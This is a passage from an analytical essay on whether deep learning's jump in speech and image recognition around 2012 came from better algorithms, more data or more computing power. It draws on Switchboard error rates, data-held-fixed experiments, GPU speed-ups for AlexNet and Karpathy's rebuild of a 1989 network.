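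Over the following years, engineers added similar techniques to the deep networks. IBM's 2015 system adapted to each speaker and still used a Gaussian mixture system to match the training recordings to their transcripts. It also merged two kinds of network, which brought the error rate to 9.3%. The rest of the improvement came from better language models, which estimate how likely a word is given the words before it. A larger model based on counts of word sequences lowered the error rate to 8.8%, a second kind of model lowered it to 8.4%, and neural network language models lowered it to 8.0%.

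That result also brought the largest proportional drop between consecutive Hub5'00 entries after 2011. The error rate fell from 10.4% to 8.0% in one year, which would have taken five to nine years at the earlier rates. That lead of four to eight years is similar to AlexNet's on ImageNet. But the drop can't all be credited to one algorithmic advance, because IBM used about 1,975 hours of training recordings in 2015, compared with 262 hours for the earlier result.

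Microsoft's 2016 system shows the same pattern of accumulating gains. Xiong and colleagues report that adding information about the speaker's voice cut errors by 5–8%, and that a training method that judges entire sequences of sounds cut them by another 7–10%. Neural language models reduced the error rate of their best individual network from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining several networks then gave 5.8%. No single entry in the speech record stands out the way AlexNet does in the ImageNet record.

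### Human parity

For years researchers took the human error rate on Switchboard to be about 4%. Xiong and colleagues found that this estimate rested on a "personal communication" whose origin they could not establish, so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added the Hub5'00 calls without telling the company. One person transcribed each call and another corrected the transcript. Their error rates were 5.9% on the Switchboard part and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's program had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers claimed human parity.

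Saon and colleagues disputed the claim in 2017. They had three people transcribe the calls independently, listening three or four times, and a senior transcriber check each version. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on the Switchboard part and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's program. Choosing the best of the three after scoring favours the humans a little, but the other two also had lower error rates on Switchboard, 5.2% and 5.6%, than Microsoft had reported for humans.

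Much of the disagreement about the human error rate on CallHome comes from small words that transcribers leave out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Listening more carefully lowers the human error rate, so there is no single human level for a program to reach. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on a different test, where careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%.

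In August 2017, Microsoft announced that its new system had reached a word error rate of 5.1%, equal to the rate IBM had measured for human transcribers. The company added that programs still had trouble with noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents, and languages with little training data.

A more serious objection is that, as Saon and colleagues point out, 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. The networks are good at memorising speech patterns from training, so they have an advantage with these speakers that they would not have with strangers.

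The results on RT-04 fit this explanation. People made slightly fewer errors on it than on the Switchboard part (4.7% compared with 5.1%), while the error rate of IBM's 2017 program was 40% higher. The program was therefore close to human accuracy on Switchboard but far behind it on RT-04. The two sets of calls may also differ in other ways that affected the results.

The overlap could also distort the trend if deep networks benefit more from familiar voices than Gaussian mixtures did, but it does not explain most of the recent progress. IBM's error rate on CallHome fell from 14.1% in 2015 to 6.8% in 2021, a larger proportional fall than on the Switchboard part. The 2021 system equalled IBM's best human transcriber on CallHome but still did worse than people on NIST's 2003 test, with error rates of 5.9% on one group of calls and 7.2% on the other, compared with 4.5% for people.

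Programs were further from matching people on other kinds of speech. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) found a significant gap between people and programs on broadcast news, even after two decades of progress. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, wrote that people still understood speech better than machines in most settings, although programs had beaten the human error rates on the two most popular tests several years earlier.

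### Errors in the answer key

The Switchboard record has the same problem as ImageNet's, because some of the reference transcripts are wrong. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check them. Most of the corrections concerned contractions. The official software had changed every "I'm" in the reference to "I am", whatever the speaker said. After Faria and colleagues corrected the transcripts and changed some of the scoring rules, the measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%.

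The slowdown after 2017 may therefore be partly an artefact of scoring. If the old answer key added two percentage points to both Microsoft's 2017 result and IBM's 2021 result, the real error rate fell from 3.1% to 2.3%, or 0.11 halvings a year instead of the 0.06 in the table. This is a rough estimate, because nobody rescored the 2017 system in this comparison.

Faria and colleagues also tested commercial services using the corrected transcripts. They gave the programs entire five-minute recordings, without the timings of individual utterances that research systems usually receive. The error rate was 4.5% for Microsoft's program, 5.0% for Amazon's and 6.4% for Google's, compared with 4.3% and 4.8% for two human transcription services. The human services cost between $1.25 and $2.75 a minute, and the programs between 3 and 8 cents. By 2022, commercial programs were close to paid transcribers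 on this test, though they may have been trained on some of these calls, which are widely distributed.

### Current tests, and whether gains come from data or design

After 2015, the leading Switchboard systems improved with almost no increase in transcribed training speech, all using about 2,000 hours. In 2016, Saon and colleagues expected further progress would probably require a breakthrough in design and "a significant increase in training data". The error rate then fell from 6.6% to 4.3% without that increase in data. Tüske and colleagues used less text for their language models, training them on 24 million words, while IBM's earlier systems had also used a collection of 560 million words.

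More training data still helped. When Xiong and colleagues trained the same network on 2,000 hours of recordings instead of 300, the error rate fell from 7.7% to 6.6% on the Switchboard part and from 17.0% to 12.5% on CallHome. In Tüske and colleagues' best systems of 2021, the same increase in data lowered the error rate from 5.0% to 4.3% on Switchboard and from 10.0% to 6.8% on CallHome. In both comparisons, the extra recordings removed 14% of the errors on Switchboard and about twice that share on CallHome, where the calls are more casual.

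Better design could replace a large amount of transcribed speech. The online results list *wer are we* records a system from December 2017, trained on about 2,000 hours, with error rates of 5.0% on Switchboard and 9.1% on CallHome. The 2021 system trained on 300 hours matched it on Switchboard and came fairly close on CallHome. In less than four years, the amount of transcribed speech needed to reach this result on Switchboard had fallen to about one-seventh. This estimate is generous, because the 300-hour system's language models were trained on the transcripts of the larger collection.

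Some of the gain from design also depended on computing power. Xiong and colleagues wrote that training their networks would have taken weeks or months on one GPU, but took one to three weeks when the work was spread over many machines. Tüske and colleagues trained their 2,000-hour systems on 24 GPUs and combined four models for their best result. Holding the recordings fixed therefore does not strictly isolate algorithmic progress.

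By 2026, the older tests left little room for improvement. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, a collection of results updated in April 2026, gives error rates of 1.5–2% for modern systems on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. That is close to the rate of mistakes in the transcripts themselves. Researchers now test systems on noisy recordings, natural conversation and many languages. These newer tests have no results from before deep learning, so they are of little use for measuring the jump of 2011.

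The methods that Hannun expected to dominate this decade also make it harder to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithm design. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on untranscribed recordings, for example by predicting the next slice of sound. In pseudo-labelling, one program transcribes recordings and a new program trains on the transcripts as if they were correct. Both are algorithmic advances, but their purpose is to let a program learn from far more speech than people could transcribe. Hannun noted that only the richest laboratories could afford to study self-supervised learning at full scale.

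## Experiments with training data held fixed

The systems in the Switchboard record were trained on different amounts of speech. At Microsoft, Seide, Li and Yu trained a Gaussian mixture system and a deep neural network on the same 309 hours of telephone calls (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011). On calls from a 2003 test, the network's word error rate was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for the Gaussian mixture system.

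### The Microsoft experiment

*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, a follow-up paper by Seide, Li and colleagues, describes both systems in detail. Each used a hidden Markov model with the same 9,304 states. English has far fewer sounds than that, but a sound changes with its neighbours. For example, the "t" in "tea" comes with a puff of air that the "t" in "stop" lacks. The model therefore has separate states for the same sound between different neighbours. It also has separate states for the beginning, middle and end of each sound, and it merges similar states.

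In the old system, each state had a mixture of 40 bell curves. The team replaced their scores with the network's and left everything else alone, including the language model. Training the network took five steps:

1. The Gaussian mixture system labelled each slice of the training recordings with a state, using the known transcripts.
2. A procedure called pretraining, which ignores the labels, gave each layer of the network sensible starting weights.
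3. The network learned to predict the label of each slice from that slice and the five on either side of it.
4. Partway through, the team used the network to relabel the recordings, then continued training.
5. The team set about two-thirds of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest, and trained the rest a little further.

The network outputs the probability of each state given the sound, but the hidden Markov model needs the likelihood of the sound given each state. To convert one into the other, the program divides each probability by the state's share of the training slices. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.4 and a rare state 0.1. If silence makes up 20% of the slices and the rare state 0.1%, their scores are 2 and 100, so the sound is much better evidence for the rare state.

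The table shows word error rates on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 and on the 2003 test. Each network row adds one change to the row above it.

| System | Weights (millions) | Hub5'00 | 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 29.4 | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one layer | 43.6 | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| + neighbouring slices | 45.1 | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| + seven layers instead of one | 45.1 | 17.1% | 19.6% |
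| + new labels | 45.1 | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| + smallest weights removed | 15.2 | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, speaker adaptation, several passes | 102.4 | 17.1% | 18.6% |

A network with one layer did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, so switching to a neural network was not an improvement by itself. Adding neighbouring slices of audio to its input cut its errors on the 2003 test by 13%, which put it slightly ahead. Gaussian mixture systems gain only about half as much from them, because their bell curves work best on numbers that vary independently, and slices a few hundredths of a second apart are very similar.

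The largest improvement came from arranging the same 45 million weights in seven layers instead of one. This cut errors by another 24%, which accounts for 6.1 of the 8.9 percentage points in error rate between the old system and the final network. That share might have been different if the team had made the changes in another order, but the table can't be used to check this because it doesn't include a seven-layer network given only one slice of audio at a time.

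### Was it depth or size?

*Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) compares networks of different depths on Hub5'00. With 2,048 units in each layer, the error rate was 24.2% for one layer, 20.4% for two, 18.4% for three and 17.2% for five. After that it hardly changed, and nine layers gave 17.0%.

These deeper networks also had more weights, so the team tried a single very wide layer with 16,000 units. It had about 156 million weights, more than three times as many as the seven-layer network, but its error rate was 22.1%, five percentage points worse. Size therefore can't explain the deep network's advantage. The old system wasn't simply too small either, since adding more bell curves to each state did not help.

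Yu and colleagues explain the benefit of depth by measuring how a small change in the input affects each layer. On average the change shrinks from one layer to the next, so the upper layers respond less to differences that don't matter, such as those between speakers. Yu and colleagues point out that this works only for speech similar to the training recordings.

Pretraining mattered less than researchers first thought. Seide and colleagues found that it lowered the error rate by nearly two points in networks with two or three layers, but by only 0.3 points in the seven-layer network. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, concluded that pretraining was unnecessary with enough labelled speech, provided the random starting weights were about the right size. They credited neural networks' success to greater depth, to sensible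 starting weights combined with much faster hardware, and to the larger number of states the networks predicted.

The Microsoft table can't show how much the larger number of states contributed, because even its one-layer networks predicted all 9,304 states. Networks of the 1990s had only one or two layers and predicted sounds without regard to the neighbouring sounds. In a short summary of the experiment, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) write that researchers had long assumed thousands of states were too many for a network to predict accurately.

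### Did familiar voices help?

Speaker overlap doesn't explain the network's lead over the Gaussian mixtures. Some speakers in the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 also appear in the training data, which could have favoured the network. But the 2003 test has no such overlap, and the network made 32% fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures on both tests.

The improvement was somewhat smaller on recordings less like the training calls. The error rate fell by 26% on voicemails, from 30.8% to 22.9%, and by 28% on teleconferences, from 33.9% to 24.4%.

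### How much extra data was the network worth?

The last row of the Microsoft table gives a first estimate of the network's data-equivalent gain. The old method needed 2,000 hours of recordings to reach 18.6% on the 2003 test, and the network reached 18.5% with 309 hours. Dividing 2,000 by 309 gives a gain of 6.5.

The two systems differed in more than the amount of data. The 2,000-hour system also used 72 bell curves per state instead of 40, adapted to each speaker, went through each recording several times, and combined the results of several models. Its training calls came from Fisher, the same collection as the test calls, while the network trained on Switchboard calls. All of this probably helped the old method. Without it, the old method would have needed more than 2,000 hours to do as well, so 6.5 is probably too low an estimate of how many times as much data it would have needed if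 data were its only advantage.

The comparison is fairer when both systems are adapted to the speaker. On Hub5'00, the adapted Gaussian mixture system had an error rate of 20.4% with 309 hours of training data and 17.1% with 2,000, a relative reduction of about 6% for each doubling of the data. The adapted network reached 15.5% with 309 hours. If the Gaussian mixture system had kept improving at the same rate, it would have needed about 5,700 hours, or 18 times as much data, to match that. The true figure may be higher, because part of that system's improvement came from using a larger model and combining several models rather than from the extra recordings.

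The gain was smaller on broadcast news. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) of work at four laboratories, reports that IBM's Gaussian mixture system had an error rate of 18.8% with 50 hours of recordings and 16.0% with 430 hours. A deep network reached 17.5% with 50 hours. If the old method's error rate fell by the same amount with each doubling of the data, it would have needed about 135 hours to reach 17.5%, a data-equivalent gain of 2.7.

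Hinton and colleagues suggest that networks learn more from the same recordings because a large share of the data helps set each weight. Each bell curve in a mixture applies to only a small fraction of the slices, so it is fitted to few examples. They compare this with describing points that lie close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula needs only a centre and a radius, but a mixture has to cover the whole surface with separate bell curves.

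More data helped the networks too. With 24 hours of recordings from Bing voice search, replacing the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks lowered the share of sentences with any mistake from 36.2% to 30.4%. Doubling the transcribed speech to 48 hours lowered it further, to 28.3%. Adding a similar amount of untranscribed speech for pretraining made almost no difference.

The kind of recording can matter more than the number of hours. Yu and colleagues trained a network on 269 hours of high-quality voice searches. Its error rate was 27.5% on similar searches, but 53.5% on versions without the high frequencies that telephone lines cut off. When they trained a network of the same design on the same 269 hours, but with those frequencies removed from 197 of them, the error rates were 28.3% and 29.3%.

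### The strength of the baseline

The network's lead depends on how much work engineers had put into the competing system. The next table compares a seven-layer network with progressively stronger Gaussian mixture systems, all trained on the same 309 hours and tested on Hub5'00.

| Refinements to the Gaussian mixtures | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 17.0% | 41% |
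| Better features and discriminative training | 23.6% | 17.1% | 28% |
| + correction for vocal tract length | 21.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| + further speaker adaptation | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |

Discriminative training adjusts the bell curves so that the correct transcript scores higher than its rivals. The correction for vocal tract length compensates for the higher resonances of smaller people's voices. The program tries stretching or compressing the frequency scale by 20 factors and keeps the one that fits the speaker best. Seide and colleagues applied the two speaker corrections to both systems.

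Correcting for differences between speakers' vocal tracts cut the errors of the Gaussian mixtures by 9% but those of the deep network by only 2%. The researchers concluded that the network had largely learned to make this correction itself. Part of its lead over the simpler systems therefore came from learning things engineers already knew how to do by hand.

The adapted system is the fairer baseline for measuring how far the state of the art moved. The network's lead over it was 20%, which new labels and the removal of small weights increased to 24%. The lead over the unadapted system matters more for a phone service that has to answer at once and can't go through a recording several times. Seide (2013), in the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, said that the improvement on Switchboard had grown to more than 40%, also comparing systems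 without speaker adaptation.

The results that Hinton and colleagues collected for five tasks show a similar pattern.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (2003 test) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (far more for the old system) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
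| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

Deep networks had lower error rates on every task, but the reductions range from 7% to 32%. The two smallest were on YouTube and broadcast news, where the Gaussian mixture systems adapted to each speaker. The reduction does not seem to depend on the amount of training data, since it was larger with 24 hours of voice searches than with 1,400 hours of YouTube videos. The tasks also differ in recording quality and network size, so adaptation may not fully explain why the reductions vary.

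The broadcast news experiments are better evidence because they change the baseline within one task. IBM's researchers also used a deep network to produce features for a Gaussian mixture system. At an early stage of tuning, these features lowered the error rate from 24.8% to 20.6%, a relative reduction of 17%. After three further refinements to both systems, the features lowered it from 18.8% to 17.5%, a reduction of 7%. With 430 hours of recordings instead of 50, the final reduction was only 3%.

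Neural networks had an even smaller lead on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences that researchers used for early experiments. The best Gaussian mixture system in the review had an error rate of 21.7% on individual speech sounds. A deep network did slightly worse, at 22.4%, when it used the standard features, which engineers had designed to suit Gaussian mixtures. With less processed input, the best network had an error rate of 20.5%. The TIMIT results alone gave little reason to expect a one-third reduction in errors on telephone calls.

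### More data for the older image methods

In image recognition, *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) also tested whether an older method, object detection with templates, would keep improving with more photographs. A template is a grid of weights for the edge directions in each part of an object, and the program slides it across a photograph to find good matches. One template can't fit a bus from both the front and the side, so a detector uses several and keeps the best score.

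For 11 kinds of object, the team collected about ten times as many training examples as the PASCAL benchmark provided. To keep the new photographs similar to the old ones, they copied the benchmark organisers' method of searching the website Flickr. They then varied the numbers of examples and templates.

For faces and buses, the improvement levelled off at about ten templates with 100 examples each. Across all 11 kinds of object, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added about the same small amount. Motorbikes improved fastest, but even extrapolating from their curve, it would take a trillion examples to reach an average precision of 95%, and the team had fewer than 9,000. Zhu and colleagues add that 95% may be impossible with these features however many examples there are.

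Some of the poor results with more data came from careless training. With standard settings, extra examples sometimes made the detectors worse, because the setting that limits overfitting has to change with the amount of data. A test that added photographs without retuning the detector would have made the older methods look worse than they were. Unusual examples also increased errors. On the same set of training images, a face template trained on every angle made 900 mistakes, while one trained only on the frontal faces made 470.

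Better algorithms helped even with the same features. A part-based model divides a template into pieces that can move, so it can recognise arrangements that never appeared in training. On buses, the part-based model raised average precision from 56% to 63%. On faces, ordinary templates reached 76% with 900 examples, while one part-based model reached 91% with fewer than 200. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ordinary templates would need ten billion examples to match it.

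That would be a data-equivalent gain of at least 50 million, which mostly reflects how little the old method improved with more data. The face comparison is also not quite like for like, because the 91% model trained on photographs with the positions of facial features marked, which gave it more information per example. A part-based model without those marks reached 79%.

Not every older method levelled off. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* describes a 2015 experiment on detecting cars and horses, in which a part-based detector improved modestly with more data and then levelled off. A method that learns a separate detector for each training example kept improving and found over 20% more of the objects with the full training set, though its overall accuracy was still lower than the part-based detector's.

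These two studies suggest that a larger PASCAL training set would not have produced a jump in detection by itself. Neither compares the older detectors with deep networks, and both are only indirect evidence about Fisher vectors, the method that AlexNet beat in 2012.

### Fisher vectors and networks on the same photographs

In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) compared Fisher vectors with convolutional networks on PASCAL's 2007 photographs, which show 20 kinds of object. They used the same type of simple classifier on top of both methods. They also applied a technique from AlexNet to Fisher vectors, training on cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph. The table shows the mean average precision.

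| Method | Original photographs | With cropped and mirrored copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Convolutional network, greyscale | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Convolutional network, colour | 77.0% | 79.9% |

The copies helped both methods by about the same amount, so they don't explain the network's lead. Colour explains only part of it, since the greyscale network was still nine points ahead of the best Fisher vectors. The choice of baseline also mattered, since comparing the network with the best earlier Fisher vector result, 61.7%, would have made its lead 18 points instead of 12.

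But before training on PASCAL, the networks had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The PASCAL training set has 5,011, so the networks learned from about 240 times as many labelled images as the Fisher vector system. The comparison holds the final training set and the test fixed, but not the total amount of data.

Pre-training on more data could improve the result further. Chatfield and colleagues list another group's network that scored 78.7% on PASCAL's 2012 photographs after pre-training on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, and 82.8% after pre-training on 1,512 categories, including some close to PASCAL's. The four-point gain came from extra photographs that would not appear in a comparison of PASCAL training sets.

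The benefit of pre-training could be credited to data or to algorithms, because it required both the photographs and a method that could carry what it learned from one task to another. Deng and colleagues report that deep networks were far better than Gaussian mixtures at using recordings in one language to improve recognition in another. Chatfield and colleagues did not train Fisher vectors on ImageNet for the PASCAL test, so their results don't show how much the old method would have gained from the same photographs.

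The 2012 ImageNet contest is a cleaner comparison. AlexNet made 37% fewer top-5 errors than the best Fisher vector entry when both were trained on the same photographs. Extra photographs therefore can't explain the gap, although it might have been smaller if both had been trained on fewer.

### What more data could have done alone

On telephone speech, more data and careful engineering could have produced much of the improvement without deep networks. Microsoft's best existing Gaussian mixture system was nearly as good as its unadapted network. A laboratory with several thousand hours of transcribed calls might have improved on that system, but each doubling of the data brought only a small gain, and transcription was expensive. For the older object detectors, adding data was not a practical option, because they would have needed far too many photographs.

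Larger datasets therefore don't explain why deep networks beat the older methods when both had the same examples. They may still partly explain why the jump came when it did, since a network with tens of millions of weights can easily memorise a small training set. Computing power is another possible explanation, because these experiments did not give both methods the same amount. The Microsoft network needed about 30 days of processing, even with graphics chips that made training at least ten times faster.

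## Experiments and estimates with computing power held fixed

Deep networks may have won because their designers suddenly had far more computing power. Computing became cheaper at a fairly steady rate, but in the years before 2012 some researchers moved their networks from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs), which gave them ten or more times as much power.

### The move to graphics chips

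According to Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, hardware became roughly 50,000 times faster from the 1960s onwards and the computation in neural networks grew in proportion, so the cost of training one stayed about the same. They place the turning point at the switch to GPUs. In 2009 networks were still too slow for large tasks, and researchers had to use small models or fewer examples. GPUs at first made training 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 more than 35 times faster.

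In their review of early speech networks, Hinton and colleagues estimated that GPUs made training ten to a hundred times faster. GPUs also sped up the trained networks. One deep network initially needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, which was too slow for live use. Storing the weights less precisely and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds, and a GPU could do it in 0.066 seconds.

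Researchers also used GPUs for machine learning methods other than neural networks. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on using them for machine learning in general, and a 2008 paper on using them for support vector machines, a popular older kind of classifier. A paper on training large neural networks with GPUs followed in 2009.

Sevilla and colleagues' data also show how unusual AlexNet's training compute was. Their trend line for the years before 2010 doubles every 21.3 months and ends at 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>, about 11 doublings more, which the old trend would have reached around 2030. The faster trend that began in 2010 would have reached it in the middle of 2014, less than two years after the contest.

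They saw no sudden jump in training compute at the changeover, but this depends partly on where the old era ends. The new trend line starts at about five times the level where the old one stops if the old era ends in 2009, and at about 33 times that level if it ends in 2011. The larger gap is close to the speed-up from GPUs, but some of it is probably an artefact, because a single straight line through six decades can't follow fast growth in the last two years and so ends too low.

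The estimates cover only the final training run of each system, because papers rarely report the trial runs that researchers use to choose a design. Faster chips sped up those trials too, so the estimates may understate how much GPUs helped.

### AlexNet without graphics chips

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 chips. OpenAI puts each chip's rated speed at 1.58 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieved a third of that.

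Two GPUs running for five and a half days do as much work as one GPU running for 11 days. If a GPU was 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor, one processor would have needed 385 days. Assuming, as OpenAI does, that programs achieve 17% of an ordinary processor's rated speed, the 385-day figure applies to a processor rated at about 88 billion operations a second. A processor rated twice as high would have taken about six months.

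The next table shows how the answer depends on the speed-up. The last two columns give the time the hardware trend would have needed to produce the same gain. One assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and the other assumes that it doubles every two and a half years, Epoch AI's estimate for GPUs.

| Speed-up from one GPU | AlexNet on one ordinary processor | Years of trend (2-year doubling) | Years of trend (2.5-year doubling) |
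|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 110 days | 7 | 8 |
| 35 times | 385 days | 10 | 13 |
| 100 times | 3 years | 13 | 17 |

These figures assume that the two kinds of chip cost about the same. On the middle estimate, switching to GPUs gave a team as much extra computing power as waiting 10 to 13 years would have. By comparison, AlexNet's result was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet record. The two numbers measure different things, but the gain in computing power was clearly large enough to matter.

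The contest entry also took more computation to train than the usual figure for AlexNet, which is OpenAI's count for a single network. One network had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation photographs. The team reached 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five similar networks, which would have taken about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to train. The four extra networks therefore improved the result by 1.8 percentage points, while a single network was already eight points ahead of ISI, the best entry using an older method.

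With only one ordinary processor and the same five or six days, such a network would have had about a seventieth of the computing power. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports one comparison that allows a rough guess at how well it would have done. A network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, trained on one GPU for about the same time, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher. Dividing the computing power by 70 means halving it about six times. If each halving added 1.2 points, the error rate would rise from 18.2% to 25.6%. If each halving raised it by the same proportion instead, it would reach 27.6%.

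ISI's error rate was 26.2%, so the network would probably have roughly matched the older methods. Extrapolating from one measured halving to six is highly speculative, and a team could have let the processor run for a year rather than a week. Still, the calculation suggests that AlexNet's design would not have produced a large jump in 2012 if its designers had been limited to one ordinary processor for a week.

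### Hardware or algorithm?

The GPUs were ordinary consumer products. The two used for AlexNet cost $500 each at launch, and any of the other teams could have bought them. Software to use them was harder to get. AlexNet's designers wrote fast GPU code for convolution and published it. They also had to fit a large network into GPUs with only 3 gigabytes of memory each, so they put half of the filters on each GPU and passed results between the two only at certain layers. The third layer, for example, took input from both GPUs, while each half of the fourth used only results from its own GPU.

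This work is hard to classify as either hardware or algorithm. The GPU code contributed nothing at a fixed number of operations, because training the network takes 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations on any chip. But on a fixed dollar budget, it let researchers do perhaps 35 times as much computation, with no change in chip prices. Neither an index of hardware prices nor a comparison at equal training compute would capture that gain.

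Rectified linear units are easier to classify as an algorithmic improvement, because they would have made the small test network train six times faster on any chip. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training it with the older units would have taken about a month instead of five and a half days. This is only a rough estimate, because the benefit varies with the design of the network.

Thompson and colleagues point out that a single 35-fold gain can't account for most of the growth in computing power after 2012, which came from running more chips for longer. In 2019 the image recogniser NoisyStudent used about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days, about as long as AlexNet used its two GPUs.

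OpenAI's estimates show the same growth among networks that competed on ImageNet. VGG, from 2014, took about 18 times as many operations as AlexNet, and the 152-layer network from 2015 took about 21 times as many. Falling GPU prices alone would have little more than doubled the computing that a fixed budget could buy over those three years. The improvements in ImageNet results after 2012 therefore came with much larger computing budgets, though the networks were also better designed.

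### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the deep learning researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate the effects of better methods and more computing power by rebuilding a network from 1989. LeCun's group had trained it to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation, while Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster.

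As far as Karpathy knows, the original images no longer exist, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST. The rebuilt network got 4.09% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.0% in the 1989 paper. He then kept the same training images and added methods that later researchers had developed.

| Change, added to those above | Passes through the training set | Test error |
|---|---|---|
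| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern output layer and measure of error | 23 | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

Modern methods cut errors by 61%, from 82 to 32 in 2,007 images. The small differences between some rows could be chance, since error rates of 4.09% and 4.38% are only five mistakes apart, but the overall improvement is too large to be explained that way.

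The experiment held the data fixed but used more computing power. The final version made 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which takes about three and a half times as much work. On the 1989 workstation it would have needed almost 12 days instead of three. The changes that needed no extra passes lowered the error rate only to 3.59%, an improvement of 12%.

Extra computing power was not enough by itself either. Karpathy found that more passes over the unaltered images made little difference to the original network, which had already learned all it could from them. Shifting the images gave it something new to learn on each pass. Most of the improvement therefore needed both new methods and longer training.

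More data helped as well. With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291, the unmodified design had an error rate of 2.74%, and adding the modern methods lowered it to 1.25%. If the two effects were independent, the expected error rate would be 1.07%, so the combination kept most of each gain. The larger set also took more training, since a hundred passes through 50,000 images is about 30 times as much as the original 23 passes through the small set.

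Karpathy also tried a very small transformer, a newer design that has largely replaced convolutional networks in language and many image tasks. It did worse than the 1989 network, which had roughly the same number of weights and operations. A transformer lacks a convolutional network's shared filters, so it has to learn more from examples.

He ran out of easy improvements at an error rate of about 1.6% and concluded that someone using modern methods in 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer. By OpenAI's method of counting, the original network took about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations to train, and AlexNet took about seven million times as many. Better methods could have made the 1989 network much more accurate at reading digits, but the experiment gives no reason to think they could have produced a network like AlexNet on a 1989 workstation.

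### Would the older methods have caught up?

A network may have beaten older methods that used far less computing power. In the fairest test, both would get the same number of operations, and engineers would tune each to use them well.

The Microsoft speech experiment came close to holding computing power fixed while varying the depth of the network. Each weight in these networks is used in one multiplication per slice of sound, so networks with the same number of weights do about the same amount of work per slice. The seven-layer network easily beat a single-layer network with as many weights, and another that did more than three times as much work per slice. Greater computing power therefore does not explain the deep network's advantage, unless its training also took many more passes through the recordings.

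Gaussian mixtures are harder to compare because no such count is available for them, but they were not short of computing resources. Hinton and colleagues explain that the standard way of training a mixture splits easily across a cluster of computers, since each machine can process its own share of the recordings and pass on the totals. A deep network adjusts its weights after every small batch of examples, so the machines would have to exchange new weights constantly. Hinton and colleagues call this difficulty in splitting up the training the networks' biggest disadvantage.

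Laboratories had used those clusters to build very large mixture systems. Google's system for voice input had trained on far more speech than the deep network that outperformed it. Microsoft's largest mixture system had nearly seven times as many parameters as the final network but did slightly worse. When IBM moved from 50 to 430 hours of broadcast news, it also tripled the number of bell curves in its model, but the two changes together removed only 15% of the errors.

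More computing power would therefore probably have improved the old speech systems only slowly, mainly by letting them use more transcribed recordings. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues expected the deep networks' lead to keep growing for some time. They saw no reason to think the existing network designs were the best possible, and thought it very likely that researchers could improve the training methods.

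Thompson and colleagues use a simulation to explain why a method built on expert knowledge can stop improving. The task is to predict a quantity from 1,000 possible factors, of which only 10 matter. An "expert" model uses 10 factors, 9 of them correct. It learns from few examples but then levels off, because it can never use the factor its designer left out. A flexible model considers all 1,000 factors. It needs 1,500 examples to predict as well as a model given the 10 correct factors does with 15. A penalty that pushes most weights to zero reduces the 1,500 to 175. With enough data, the flexible model overtakes the expert one.

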